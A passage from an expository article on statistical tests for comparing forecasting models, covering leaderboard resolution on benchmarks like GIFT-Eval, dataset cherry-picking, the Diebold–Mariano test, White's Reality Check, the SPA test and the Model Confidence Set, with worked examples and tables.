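The standard error is larger when tasks from one source deviate in the same direction, because their deviations add up, whereas unrelated deviations partly cancel. Suppose again that a researcher enters each of the ten example datasets at four horizons, with identical results at each horizon. An ordinary t-test on the 40 rows gives a standard error of 0.008 and t = 5.0 for A against B. CR2 gives 0.017 and t = 2.42, the same as for ten rows.

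The threshold for t also depends on how evenly the tasks are spread across datasets. GIFT-Eval has 28 datasets, but four of them supply a third of its 97 tasks. For pairs of models in its top ten, the test therefore uses between 11 and 17 degrees of freedom instead of 27, which raises the threshold slightly.

The exact sign-flip test is based on the idea that if two models are equally good, swapping their names on all the tasks of one source should make no difference. The test tries every combination of such swaps, and its p-value is the share of combinations that produce a gap at least as large as the observed one. For 28 datasets there are 2<sup>28</sup>, or about 268 million, combinations. The Wilcoxon test is the same test applied to ranked differences, so both have the same smallest possible p-value. For A and B, 50 of the 1,024 combinations produce an average gap of 0.042 or more in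 either direction. This gives a p-value of 0.049, the same as the Wilcoxon test.

Sikder and Pillutla prove that this test keeps the false positive rate at or below 5% for any number of sources of any size, if the two models are interchangeable within every source. For example, a large win for one model on the electricity data must be as likely as an equally large win for the other. When there are too many combinations to list, researchers can use a random sample of them, which is called the wild cluster bootstrap. With 99,999 random combinations, its p-values on GIFT-Eval were within 0.0035 of the exact ones.

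The table below compares the procedures by the false-positive rates that the paper found in simulated tables with the layout of GIFT-Eval and in resampled real scores. The last column is for the percentile bootstrap, which redraws the tasks or datasets many times and declares a difference if the middle 95% of the recalculated gaps excludes zero under both schemes.

| Data with no true difference | CR2 | Wild cluster bootstrap | t-test on dataset averages | Percentile bootstrap |
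|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks independent | 5.0% | 5.0% | 4.9% | 4.4% |
| Correlation 0.1 within datasets | 5.0% | 4.6% | 4.9% | 6.0% |
| Correlation 0.3 | 4.8% | 4.7% | 5.5% | 7.0% |
| Correlation 0.3, with more extreme values | 4.4% | 4.8% | 4.7% | 8.1% |
| Correlation 0.5, strongly skewed differences | 6.8% | 7.0% | 5.4% | 9.5% |
| Real differences in rank, resampled | 5.2% | 5.4% | 6.0% | 6.1% |

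The percentile bootstrap produces too many false positives whenever tasks from the same dataset are correlated. The other three procedures keep the false positive rate close to 5%, except when strongly skewed differences violate the interchangeability assumption. All four are unreliable with the geometric mean.

### What six leaderboards can resolve

Sikder and Pillutla built a tool, Vernier, that calculates a leaderboard's resolution from its published scores. The models in fourth and fifth place on GIFT-Eval illustrate the calculation. In September 2026 their mean ranks were 0.91 places apart, with a standard error of 2.24. The number of datasets needed to detect a gap of that size is

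28 × (2.80 × 2.24 ÷ 0.91)² ≈ 1,330

With unrounded figures, the number needed is 1,342 datasets, 48 times as many as GIFT-Eval has. The calculation assumes that new datasets would vary as much as the existing ones. The researchers found that scores varied about 1.25 times as much on the parts of fev-bench that share no source with GIFT-Eval as they did on GIFT-Eval itself. With that much variation, about 2,100 datasets would be needed.

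The smallest gap that the test can detect differs from pair to pair. The models in first and second place were 4.25 places apart on average, but the gap was not significant (p = 0.19) because its standard error was 3.05. The gap between the models in ninth and tenth place was only 1.33 places, but it was significant before correction (p = 0.036) because its standard error was 0.59. The standard error is small when one model leads the other by a similar margin on most datasets.

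Vernier reports the median resolution of the nine neighbouring pairs in the top ten and its ratio to the median gap between neighbours. If the ratio is above 1, the typical gap is too small for the leaderboard to detect reliably.

| Leaderboard | Sources | Resolution | Median gap | Ratio | Neighbouring pairs that differ, uncorrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GIFT-Eval (mean rank) | 28 | 6.80 | 0.91 | 7.5 | 1 of 9 |
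| fev-bench (win rate, points) | 39 | 7.51 | 2.08 | 3.6 | 0 of 9 |
| fev-bench-mini, a 20-task subset (win rate, points) | 15 | 15.3 | 2.18 | 7.0 | 1 of 9 |
| Chronos Benchmark II (mean rank) | 19 | 4.24 | 0.22 | 19 | 0 of 9 |
| TIME (logarithm of the geometric mean) | 39 | 0.0238 | 0.0021 | 11 | 0 of 9 |
| BOOM, each series as a source (mean rank) | 2,554 | 0.196 | 0.312 | 0.63 | 9 of 9 |
| BOOM, grouped by domain (mean rank) | 23 | 0.635 | 0.312 | 2.04 | 5 of 9 |

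On five of the six leaderboards, the resolution is 3.6 to 19 times the median gap. The top ten models on GIFT-Eval span 11 places in mean rank, less than twice the resolution of 6.8. BOOM is the exception, but only if each of its 2,554 series counts as an independent source.

Two checks support the figure of 6.8 places for GIFT-Eval. Leaving out any one dataset kept it between 6.17 and 7.43. When the researchers added a true difference of 6.8 places to all nine pairs in resampled real data, the test detected it 75% of the time on average, as the standard errors predict.

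However, the meaning of a rank place changes with the number of models compared. By mid-November 2026, GIFT-Eval displayed 170 entries, up from 128, on the same datasets. Its resolution had worsened to 17.3 places and the median gap had shrunk to 0.48, a ratio of 36. Adding models to a leaderboard cannot make up for a lack of datasets.

Differences between models are usually harder to detect in a subset of a leaderboard than in the whole. GIFT-Eval lets users filter results by domain, horizon or frequency. Sikder and Pillutla tested ten of these subsets and could not separate any neighbouring pair of models in any of them. The ratio reached 43 for economics and finance, which has only six tasks. Three of the ten subsets had a different leader from the full ranking. A company that picks the leading model in its industry's category is probably relying on even weaker evidence than the full ranking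 provides.

A very small gap between models may not matter to anyone, so failing to detect it with 28 datasets is not necessarily a defect. The problem arises when a paper presents a model's rank as an achievement. Timestral, a model new in November 2026, ranked third on TIME, fourth on fev-bench and eleventh on GIFT-Eval, but it did not differ significantly from the model directly above or below it on any of them.

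### What choosing the datasets can do

Removing one dataset can change a result. In the example table, the Wilcoxon test gives a p-value of 0.049 for A against B. Without dataset 5, the larger of B's two wins, the p-value falls to 0.008, and A is significantly better than every other model after Holm's correction over all six pairs, with adjusted p-values of at most 0.031. If dataset 4, A's largest win, is removed instead, the p-value rises to 0.098 and the difference is not significant even before correction.

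Dataset 5 is also the only one that can be removed without raising the p-value above 5%. Even removing dataset 3, which B won by the smallest margin in the table, makes the result insignificant, because the test loses an observation and B's other win still has a high rank.

Someone who reports only some of the datasets has even more freedom to get a significant result. There are 210 ways to choose six of the ten, and in 28 of them A wins on all six, which gives a p-value of 0.031. A reader who sees only those six cannot tell that B won on two of the others.

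*The UCR Time Series Archive* (2018), which describes a public collection of time series classification datasets, gives a deliberately absurd example of a "new method" that deletes the first quarter of every series before measuring the distance between series as usual. The method beat the baseline on all twenty selected datasets, and a sign test on those wins would give a p-value of about two in a million. On the full archive, however, the method did not improve on the baseline. The paper adds that outsiders cannot tell whether researchers chose a subset fairly before calculating any results or chose it to favour their method.

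*Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting* measures how much the choice of datasets can improve a model's ranking. The researchers ran 13 models, seven classical and six based on neural networks, on common datasets from eight sources. They then looked for the selection of datasets on which each model ranked highest.

| Datasets reported | Models that could rank first | Models that could rank in the top three |
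|---|---|---|
| 3 | 54% | 92% |
| 4 | 46% | 77% |
| 6 | – | 77% |

Two neural networks, Informer and TCN, ranked anywhere from first to last depending on the dataset. A researcher could still choose five datasets that made Informer look like the best model, or six that did so for TCN. Exponential smoothing and the neural network NHITS had the best median rank over all datasets, and exponential smoothing's rank varied less. Testing on six datasets instead of three reduced the risk of naming the wrong model as best by about 40%.

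These percentages show what an author could achieve by choosing datasets selectively, not how often authors do so. They also depend on the 13 models compared, because more models can come out best when several perform similarly. With four datasets, which the paper describes as the usual number, a Wilcoxon test cannot find a significant difference, but an author could make any one of almost half the models look best.

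### Growing and thinning a benchmark

In *Rethinking Multimodal Time-Series Forecasting Evaluation*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested how the number of series in a benchmark affects the ranking of models. They introduced TimesX, a benchmark of 190 series with accompanying text, such as descriptions of related events. They drew 20 random subsets of each size from 10 to 190 series and scored every model on each subset. With 10 to 40 series, the models' score ranges were wide and overlapped strongly, so the ranking could change with the selection. With more series, the ranges narrowed and the order became more stable.

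The error ranges narrow partly because larger subsets of the same 190 series have more series in common, and at 190 all 20 subsets are identical. The overlap between the models' ranges at small sizes also exaggerates the uncertainty about their order, because a subset of difficult series raises every model's error at once, and a paired comparison removes this shared variation. Of the 190 series, 120 are Google search trends and the rest are commodity prices and exchange rates, so the order may be stable for these kinds of data but change for others.

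Gusev and Zaytsev (2026), in *Benchmarking on Tasks That Matter*, tried to shrink benchmarks without changing the ranking of models. They described each dataset by measurable features and used these to select a varied subset, for example by repeatedly adding the dataset least similar to those already chosen. In time series classification, the ranking on five selected datasets had a correlation of 0.95 with the ranking on all 112. For recommender systems, with 30 datasets, careful selection was hardly better than random.

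A ranking from five datasets can have a correlation of 0.95 with the ranking from all the available datasets and still order close competitors differently. If 20 models form ten neighbouring pairs and every pair swaps places, the correlation with the original order is still 0.985. A small subset can separate good models from poor ones with little computation, which is useful during development, but it can't show which of two leading models is better. Gusev and Zaytsev also treat the ranking on all the available datasets as the correct one, so their result doesn't measure how well that ranking would hold on others.

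A third study, *LiveHouse-TS* (Wen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), scored eight pretrained models and four classical methods on forecasts made before the outcomes were known. GIFT-Eval, fev-bench and TIME largely agree on the order of the pretrained models, with Chronos-2 first, followed by TiRex and TimesFM-2.5. But in the live ranking for June 2026, Moirai-2.0 and Toto-1.0 came first and second on a measure that scores the whole predicted range of outcomes, while Chronos-2 and TimesFM-2.5 were last among the pretrained models. The leader also changed in the weekly rankings.

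Wen and colleagues attribute the reversal largely to how well the models cope with changing data. But the live ranking rests on only ten datasets, and Wilcoxon tests with Holm's correction showed no significant difference between any two of the twelve models. Under the Nemenyi test, mean ranks must differ by about 5.3 places to be significantly different. Moirai-2.0, with a mean rank of 2.30, was therefore significantly better than TimesFM-2.5 at 9.20 but not Chronos-2 at 7.25. The ranking also depended on the error measure, and TimesFM-2.5 had the best mean rank for squared error. The study gives good reason to doubt that results on older test data predict current performance, but weekly changes at the top may be due to chance.

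### If the datasets are not a random sample

A more basic objection is that benchmark datasets are not a random sample from any population. Demšar writes that running algorithms on several datasets "naturally gives a sample of independent measurements", but nobody has a list of all forecasting problems to sample from. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that the regions, subjects and availability of their data sources may bias their ranking, and warn against treating it as proof that a model is universally superior. Without random sampling, it is unclear what the probability in a p-value refers to.

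One answer is that a significant result applies to other datasets collected in the same way. Sikder and Pillutla say their tests check whether the order of the models would survive "an equally reasonable draw of datasets" from the population the leaderboard samples. Different teams have assembled different benchmarks, so this can be partly tested. Scores vary 1.25 times as much on the parts of fev-bench unrelated to GIFT-Eval as they do on GIFT-Eval, which suggests that tests on GIFT-Eval somewhat understate the uncertainty about other data. An increase of that size would lower the t statistic for A against B from 2.42 to 1.93, and the difference would no longer be significant, though a clear win would be.

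The sign-flip test doesn't require treating the datasets as a sample from a population. It computes how often the gap between two models would be as large if their names were swapped at random on each dataset. In a drug trial, researchers assign treatments at random, so this kind of calculation matches how the data were produced. In a forecasting benchmark, both models run on every dataset and nothing is assigned at random. The p-value then measures how consistently one model beats the other on these datasets, not whether it would do so on new ones.

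The tests are largely pointless for a fixed set of series that a company will forecast anyway, but they are useful as a minimum requirement for a general claim. If a lead could easily be due to chance even under the favourable assumption of random sampling, the author has little basis for claiming that it will carry over to other data. The requirement can be unfair to a model, for example when a method designed for irregular sales is tested mainly on electricity demand.

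A hundred additional electricity datasets from independent sources would make the p-value more reliable for electricity demand but would provide almost no evidence about retail sales. Researchers therefore need to consider which domains the datasets cover as well as how many there are. They can also define the population of datasets by writing down a rule before running any model, such as "every public retail dataset with at least two years of daily sales", and then reporting the results for every dataset that meets it.

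## Choosing the best of many models on one dataset

A utility that forecasts only its own electricity demand does not need to know how its models would compare on other datasets. But a model may have done best in the test period by luck, since that period covers only some of the dates on which the utility needs a forecast. Economists check for this by treating the forecasts made at different dates as the sample.

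### The Diebold–Mariano test

Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano proposed the standard test for comparing two sets of forecasts in 1995. It uses the loss differential, which is the difference between the two losses at each date:

d<sub>t</sub> = L(B's error at date t) − L(A's error at date t)

L is the loss function, such as absolute or squared error. The null hypothesis is that the expected value of d<sub>t</sub> is zero, so both sets of forecasts have the same expected loss. Two sets of forecasts can have the same expected squared error but different expected absolute errors.

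The calculation resembles a paired t-test with dates instead of datasets, except that errors at neighbouring dates are often correlated. Suppose a shop forecasts its sales two months ahead, and a competitor closes unexpectedly in March. The shop made its forecasts for March and April in January and February, so both are likely to be too low. Even the best possible forecasts for h steps ahead can have errors that are correlated up to h − 1 steps apart. The test therefore adds these correlations to the variance:

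ω² = γ<sub>0</sub> + 2 × (γ<sub>1</sub> + ... + γ<sub>h−1</sub>)

DM = √T × d̄ ÷ ω

T is the number of forecasts, d̄ is the average loss differential, γ<sub>0</sub> is the variance of the differentials, and γ<sub>j</sub> is the covariance between differentials j dates apart. With many forecasts, DM approximately follows a normal distribution, so values beyond ±1.96 are significant at the 5% level.

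With few forecasts, this rejects the null hypothesis too often. In 1997, Harvey, Leybourne and Newbold proposed multiplying DM by

√((T + 1 − 2h + h(h − 1)/T) ÷ T)

and comparing the result with Student's t distribution with T − 1 degrees of freedom.

Suppose dataset 4 in the example table is a single monthly series, and models A and B each made 12 two-month-ahead forecasts for it. Each loss is an absolute error divided by the denominator of MASE, so the average losses are the MASE scores of 0.60 and 0.72.

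| Month | A's loss | B's loss | Differential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.85 | +0.30 |
| 2 | 0.62 | 0.96 | +0.34 |
| 3 | 0.48 | 0.74 | +0.26 |
| 4 | 0.70 | 0.84 | +0.14 |
| 5 | 0.66 | 0.68 | +0.02 |
| 6 | 0.71 | 0.65 | −0.06 |
| 7 | 0.58 | 0.56 | −0.02 |
| 8 | 0.52 | 0.60 | +0.08 |
| 9 | 0.49 | 0.69 | +0.20 |
| 10 | 0.63 | 0.81 | +0.18 |
| 11 | 0.60 | 0.66 | +0.06 |
| 12 | 0.66 | 0.60 | −0.06 |

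A's lead comes in runs, with most of it in the first three months. An ordinary paired t-test ignores this and gives t = 3.01 and a p-value of 0.012. For the Diebold–Mariano test, γ<sub>0</sub> is 0.01753 and γ<sub>1</sub> is 0.01073, so ω² is 0.01753 + 2 × 0.01073 = 0.0390. DM is then 2.10, with a p-value of 0.035. The correction multiplies DM by 0.874, which gives 1.84 and a p-value of 0.093, so the difference is no longer significant.

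For forecasts one step ahead, the formula has no covariances, and the corrected statistic equals the paired t-statistic. At long horizons, the variance estimate becomes unreliable. If the same 12 differentials came from forecasts six months ahead, the formula would include five covariances, several of them negative. These would lower ω² from 0.0390 to 0.0071, and the corrected p-value would be 0.022.

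The variance estimate can be negative, and the test statistic is then undefined. *Forecast Evaluation Tests and Negative Long-run Variance Estimates in Small Samples* (Harvey, Leybourne and Whitehouse, 2017) reports simulations of how often this happens. With forecasts six steps ahead, the estimate was negative in about 20% of samples of 16 forecasts and more than 40% of samples of eight, but rarely in samples of 64. Diebold and Mariano had suggested treating a negative estimate as zero, but a two-sided test then always rejects the null hypothesis, which produces many false positives. For forecasts several steps ahead, Harvey and colleagues recommend a version of the test by Coroneo and Iacone, which always gives a positive variance estimate. They also name four published studies that used the standard test on fewer than 25 forecasts at horizons of six steps or more.

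A significant result shows that the two sets of forecasts differ in expected loss, provided the pattern of differentials stays stable over time. It does not show that A would do better on another series, or if the data changed in a way they did not during the test period.

### Comparing forecasts and comparing models

In *Comparing Predictive Accuracy, Twenty Years Later*, Diebold (2015) warns that the test "was not intended for comparing models". It compares forecasts, wherever they come from, but most researchers use it to decide which of two models is better by holding back the end of a series and forecasting it as if it were unknown. Diebold argues that methods using the whole sample are simpler and more convincing for that purpose. In a comment on the paper, Hansen and Timmermann (2015) reply that the test would have had limited success if it applied only to judgmental forecasts, such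 as those in surveys, because there are so few of them.

The distinction between testing whether a variable has predictive value and choosing the more accurate forecast matters most when one model contains the other. Suppose the benchmark forecasts that next month's value will equal this month's, and a larger model adds an effect of the interest rate. If the interest rate has no effect, the larger model will still estimate a small one, which adds noise to its forecasts. Clark and West (2005), in *Approximately Normal Tests for Equal Predictive Accuracy in Nested Models*, point out that this noise makes its expected squared error higher than the benchmark's. They estimate the effect of the noise and remove it before testing. Their test is suitable for checking whether the interest rate helps to predict the series at all. Someone choosing between the two forecasts should compare the unadjusted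 errors, because the noise affects the forecasts they would use.

A related problem arises when two models share only some components. If only the shared components matter, the models produce nearly the same forecasts, so the loss differential hardly varies and the test statistic no longer follows its usual distribution. Corradi, Fosten and Gutknecht (2024), in *Predictive Ability Tests with Possibly Overlapping Models*, avoid this by adding a small random number to both the numerator and the denominator of the statistic.

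Diebold's advice to use the whole sample is harder to follow for large neural networks, which can fit their training data almost perfectly whether or not they forecast well. Forecasts on held-out data are therefore usually the best evidence available. The test then applies only to those forecasts, and the same network trained with another random seed would produce different ones.

### Testing the best of many models against a benchmark

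The Diebold–Mariano test is valid for two sets of forecasts chosen in advance. *A Reality Check for Data Snooping* (White, 2000) describes what can go wrong when someone tries many models and tests only the best. A swindler sends a free stock market newsletter to a large group of people, predicting a rise to half of them and a fall to the other half. Each week after that, only those who received the correct prediction get another newsletter, and the swindler splits them in the same way. If the swindler starts with 10,240 people, ten of them will have received ten correct predictions in a row, and they may be willing to pay for the next one.

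White's Reality Check tests the best model while accounting for the search that found it. For each model k, let f<sub>k</sub> be its expected advantage over a benchmark, for example the benchmark's expected squared error minus the model's. The null hypothesis is that the largest f<sub>k</sub> is zero or less, so that no model is better than the benchmark. The test works as follows:

1. Calculate each model's average advantage over the n forecasts, and multiply the largest by √n.
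2. Create an artificial test period of the same length by joining random blocks of consecutive dates from the real one. Use the same dates for every model.
3. Recalculate each model's average advantage and subtract its original value, so that every model is as good as the benchmark apart from chance. Multiply the largest result by √n.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times. The p-value is the share of repetitions in which the result is at least as large as the number from step 1.

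The blocks preserve the correlation between neighbouring dates, and using the same dates for all models preserves the correlation between models. White draws blocks of random length, a method called the stationary bootstrap.

In a one-sided test at the 5% level, a single model needs an advantage of 1.64 standard errors to be significant, while the best of ten models with independent advantages needs 2.57. In practice the models' advantages are correlated. The bootstrap accounts for this correlation when setting the threshold, whereas Bonferroni's correction assumes the worst case.

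Poor models weaken the test because step 3 treats every model as if it were as good as the benchmark. Suppose model A leads the benchmark by 0.10 with a standard error of 0.03. If A is the only model tested, its p-value is 0.0004. Adding an erratic model that trails the benchmark by 1.0 with a standard error of 0.5 raises A's p-value to 0.42, because after the subtraction this model leads by more than 0.10 by chance in about 42% of repetitions.

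Peter Hansen's test of superior predictive ability (SPA), published in 2005, has the same null hypothesis but corrects this weakness in two ways. It divides each model's advantage by its standard error, so erratic models no longer dominate. It also keeps clearly worse models at their observed disadvantage instead of treating them as equal to the benchmark. With 60 forecasts, a model counts as clearly worse if it is more than about 1.7 standard errors behind the benchmark. The bad model in the example is two standard errors behind, so it has almost no effect on the p-value.

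*4Cast Lab* (Gogas, 2026), a technical note on the free forecasting software of the same name, shows how much these choices matter. Gogas simulated monthly series of 300 observations and used the last 60 to test ten machine learning models against a random walk, which forecasts that future values will equal the latest one. In two of the four designs, the series was a random walk, so any apparent success was a false positive. In the other two, a predictor contained a weak or a strong signal.

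| Rule for declaring success | Random walk (two designs) | Weak signal | Strong signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of ten models on the test data beats the random walk | 32% | 49% | 87% |
| Diebold–Mariano test of the model chosen on training data | 0–1% | 5% | 36% |
| Reality Check | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| SPA test | 1–5% | 9% | 43% |

The Reality Check never rejected the null hypothesis, even when the signal was strong. The SPA test kept false rejections within 5% and found the strong signal more often than the Diebold–Mariano test, but still missed it more than half the time. With 60 forecasts, a non-significant result is therefore weak evidence that a model is useless. The simulation also exposed a software error that produced an SPA p-value near 0 instead of 1 when no model beat the benchmark. This error had caused false rejections in 22% and 32% of the datasets in the two random-walk designs.

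Rejecting the null hypothesis of either test shows that at least one model beats the benchmark. It does not show that the model with the best score is better than the second or third, and a model can beat the benchmark simply because the benchmark is weak. StepM, a related procedure by Romano and Wolf, identifies all the models that beat the benchmark. The Python package arch includes it along with the other tests.

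Like other corrections, the tests account only for the models that the researcher enters. In Gogas's software these are the ten models of a single run, so the p-values do not account for repeated runs with different settings or targets.

### The Model Confidence Set

Often there is no natural benchmark, and the forecaster only wants to know which models could be the best. Hansen, Lunde and Nason (2011), in *The Model Confidence Set*, propose a procedure that starts with all the models and removes them one at a time:

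1. Test the null hypothesis that all remaining models have the same expected loss.
2. If the test does not reject it, stop. The remaining models form the set.
3. If the test rejects it, remove the worst model and return to step 1.

The recommended version calculates the t statistic for every pair of remaining models and uses the largest, known as the range statistic. A block bootstrap tests whether it is larger than chance would explain. If so, the worse-performing model in that pair is removed from the set.

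For a 90% set, each test uses a 10% threshold. With enough data, the set contains all of the best models in at least 90% of samples. Repeating the test does not raise the error rate, because a best model is at risk of removal only after the worse models have been removed, and the procedure stops at the first test that does not reject equal accuracy.

Each model also receives a p-value, which is the largest p-value among the tests up to its removal. The following invented results are for the four models on dataset 4:

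| Models remaining | p-value for equality | Next model to remove | Its Model Confidence Set p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | 0.01 | D | 0.01 |
| A, B, C | 0.15 | B | 0.15 |
| A, C | 0.12 | C | 0.15 |
| A | – | – | 1.00 |

The 90% set contains A, B and C, because the second test does not reject equality at the 10% level. An 80% set would contain only A. A higher confidence level gives a larger set, as with confidence intervals. A has a p-value of 1.00 because it would be the last model eliminated, not because it is certain to be the best.

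The size of the set depends on how informative the data are. Hansen and colleagues applied the procedure to 25 regressions that describe how the US central bank sets interest rates. The data were enough to exclude the regressions that ignored the previous interest rate, but not to choose among measures of economic activity. A model may therefore be in the set because it is good or because the data are too limited to show that it is bad.

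Removal from the set is stronger evidence, since it means the model did significantly worse than at least one other. It does not show that the model is useless, or that any of the remaining models beats a naive forecast, unless the naive forecast was among the candidates. The set always contains at least one model, even if all the candidates are poor.

Hansen and colleagues advise caution when the forecasts come from models with estimated parameters, especially if one model contains another, for the same reasons that complicate the Diebold–Mariano test. In *Corrigendum to "The Model Confidence Set"*, Hansen, Nason and Lunde (2014) report that a programming error affected some of the original paper's simulations and its inflation forecasting results, because the code paired a test with a removal rule that did not match it. They recommend the range statistic over the original paper's alternative,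 which tends to leave more models in the set.

### Ten models on 59 series

Gogas also tested the ten models on real data. He drew 60 monthly series at random from the M4 competition and excluded one for technical reasons. The median test period was 62 months, and the benchmark was usually a random walk.

| Months ahead | 1 | 3 | 6 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of ten models on the test data beats the benchmark | 78% | 83% | 85% | 68% |
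| Model chosen on training data beats the benchmark | 69% | 69% | 61% | 36% |
| Same, with a significant Diebold–Mariano test | 44% | 47% | 39% | 8% |
| SPA test rejects | 47% | 56% | 51% | 29% |
| Reality Check rejects | 20% | 17% | 14% | 3% |
| Average number of models in the 90% set | 4.6 | 4.6 | 4.3 | 3.9 |

On a typical series, five years of monthly forecasts ruled out just over half of the models and left about four that could be the best. A results table would still show a single winner for each series.

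The sets are slightly smaller at 12 months, although forecasting that far ahead is harder. One likely reason is that models based on decision trees cannot extend a trend beyond the values in their training data, and larger failures are easier to detect. The random forest's average MASE rose from 1.50 at one month to 2.71 at 12 months. A small set therefore need not mean that the surviving models are good. On about a third of the series, none of the ten models beat the benchmark at 12 months, yet each of those series still has a Model Confidence Set.

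More forecasts do not always reduce the set. Gogas ran the same models on the US unemployment rate, with 185 months in the test period for one-month forecasts, and all ten models remained in the set at every horizon. At 12 months, gradient boosting's error was 19% lower than the random walk's, but the SPA test gave a p-value of 0.12. Most of the error came from April 2020, when unemployment jumped from 4.4% to 14.8%, so the comparison depended largely on a single event.

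### Why verdicts on single datasets do not add up

The tests in this section, like the Diebold–Mariano test, estimate how much a model's lead changes from month to month within one series, whereas Demšar's tests estimate how much it changes from one dataset to another. Model A can have a very stable lead over time on three of five datasets while model B has a very stable lead on the other two.

The Model Confidence Set also uses average losses instead of ranks, and it has no separate post-hoc test. Its removal rule matches its test, so whenever the test rejects equality, the rule identifies a model to remove. In Demšar's C4.5 example, by contrast, the Friedman test rejected equality but the Nemenyi test did not identify which models differed.

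When researchers run one of these tests on each of many datasets, the number of significant results depends on the length of the test periods. Suppose A's expected lead over B is 0.2 standard deviations of the monthly differential on each of 30 datasets, and the months are independent. The Diebold–Mariano test will find a significant difference on about 10 of the 30 datasets with 60 months of data each, and on about 26 with 240 months. The lead is the same in both cases, so the number of significant wins is a poor measure of how general it is.

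Counting how often a model appears in the Model Confidence Set has the opposite problem, because short test periods keep weak models in. It can also overlook the best overall choice. Imagine three models on two datasets with very long test periods:

| | Dataset 1 | Dataset 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| Y | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Z | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 |

The set contains only X on the first dataset and only Y on the second. Z is in neither set, although it has the lowest average error and would be the safest choice for a third dataset.

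Errors also accumulate over many separate tests. If each of 59 independent sets has a 10% chance of missing the best model, about six will miss it on average, and the chance that all 59 contain it is 0.2%. Fosten and Gutknecht (2021) note in *Horizon confidence sets* that, for the same reason, running the procedure separately at each forecast horizon may remove more models than the evidence justifies. Their alternative tests all horizons jointly but still produces a set for each one, and they suggest that it could also compare models across countries. Richard (2023), in *Model Confidence Sets in Multivariate Systems*, extends the Model Confidence Set to produce a single set for several target variables. Both methods deal with the accumulation of errors, but their conclusions apply only to the horizons, countries or variables tested, and they don't estimate how the models would compare on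 new ones.

A claim about new datasets requires a test with one row per dataset. The Model Confidence Set can be used this way if each row holds the models' average scaled errors on one dataset instead of their errors on one forecast date. However, its guarantee holds only for large samples, so it is doubtful with ten datasets.

The M4 results show that a sign test across series can detect a difference that is unclear from counting significant results on individual series. At 12 months, the model chosen on training data was significantly better than the benchmark on 8% of the series and significantly worse on 17%, with no significant difference on the rest. The chosen model had the lower error on only 21 of the 59 series, and a sign test on that count favours the benchmark, with a p-value of about 0.04. At one month, the chosen model had the lower error on 41 series, and the sign test favours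 it, with a p-value of about 0.004. Gogas drew the series at random from the monthly M4 series with 150 to 500 observations, so these p-values apply to that collection and have a clearer meaning than most in forecasting.

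## Reporting the size of the difference instead of a verdict

Most of the procedures described so far conclude only whether two models differ significantly. In *Significance Tests Harm Progress in Forecasting* (2007), J. Scott Armstrong argued that forecasters should stop publishing such conclusions and report how large the differences are. Several newer methods for comparing models do report the size of the difference, and some of them also keep the p-value.

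### Armstrong's case against the tests

Significance tests were the norm in forecasting research when Armstrong was writing. In one 2005 issue of the *International Journal of Forecasting*, 11 of the 12 papers used them, including one of his own.

Some of his objections concern misuse. Researchers, reviewers and students misread test results, even after training, and journals are reluctant to publish results that are not significant. His other objections apply even to tests done correctly. The null hypothesis is often one nobody believes, such as that the price of cars has no effect on car sales, so rejecting it teaches us nothing. A test can also make researchers think the analysis is finished before they have asked how much a method improves accuracy, and under what conditions.

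Armstrong also considers the tests unnecessary. He says the 139 forecasting principles in his handbook would be the same if the underlying studies had not used significance tests. He cites Schmidt and Hunter, who spent three years looking for cases in which a test had contributed to science and found none. He does allow for uses other than reporting findings, such as flagging problems in quality control or deciding whether to adjust a forecast for seasonality.

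Armstrong's main example is the retest of the M3 competition, in which Koning and colleagues called the advantage of combining forecasts "not proven". He argues that they tested a different claim from the organisers'. The organisers found that the combination's error was 4.7% lower than that of the typical method in it. The retest compared the combination with all of its components, including the best one. Forecasters seldom know in advance which method will be best, so Armstrong considers the typical method the relevant comparison. He worries that readers of the retest will stop combining forecasts.

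He supports this with 30 earlier comparisons. Combining forecasts reduced the error in all of them, by between 3.4% and 24.2% and by 12.5% on average. Some comparisons covered as few as six forecasts, so their differences might not have been significant in a test.

The perfect record is largely a matter of arithmetic. If a forecaster averages several forecasts with equal weights, the absolute error of the result can never exceed the average of their absolute errors, and the same holds for squared errors. Testing whether such a combination beats its typical component is therefore pointless, as Armstrong says. Counting the studies in which it did is also pointless, because only the size of the reduction in error is informative.

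Three replies appeared in the same issue, from Keith Ord in *Comments on "Significance tests harm progress in forecasting"* (2007), Paul Goodwin in *Should we be using significance tests in forecasting research?* (2007), and Herman Stekler, a co-author of the M3 retest. In his rejoinder, *Statistical Significance Tests are Unnecessary Even When Properly Done and Properly Interpreted* (2007), Armstrong writes that all three agreed that researchers often misuse the tests and that readers misinterpret them. Two of the three rejected his main claim, that tests are unnecessary even when researchers use and interpret them correctly. Armstrong did not soften that claim, writing in a comment printed in Decision Science News' *Should you test for statistical significance?* that tests "should never be used".

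Later simulations support part of his case. Costantini and Kunst (2021), in *On using predictive-ability tests in the selection of time-series prediction models*, compared ways of choosing a forecasting model for series from known processes. Requiring the difference in error to be significant improved accuracy in some small samples, but in many cases it was best to choose the model with the lower error regardless of significance. This is relevant to someone picking a model for one series, because choosing the wrong one of two nearly equal models does little harm. An author who claims that a new model is better in general has to show that its lead would recur on other data, which the simulations did not test.

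The dispute is also narrower than Armstrong's title suggests, because he recommends replacing tests with confidence intervals. If a 95% interval for the difference between two models excludes zero, the matching test gives a p-value below 5%. The interval therefore shows whether the difference is significant and also estimates its size. Dropping tests without adding intervals would leave readers with tables like GIFT-Eval's strict ranking of 128 entries, where they cannot tell a reliable lead from one due to chance.

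### What a p-value leaves out

A p-value combines the size of a difference with its consistency and the number of observations, and a reader can't separate them. In the example table, model A beats both C and D on nine of the ten datasets, and the Wilcoxon test gives a p-value of 0.004 for each pair. But A's average MASE is 0.063 lower than C's and 0.180 lower than D's.

In *Time for a Change*, Benavoli and colleagues show the same problem within single datasets by comparing naive Bayes with AODE over 100 rounds of training and testing. The p-value was about 0.001 on two of the datasets, but the differences in accuracy spanned about 35 percentage points on one and about seven on the other. On the first, each classifier was ahead in some rounds.

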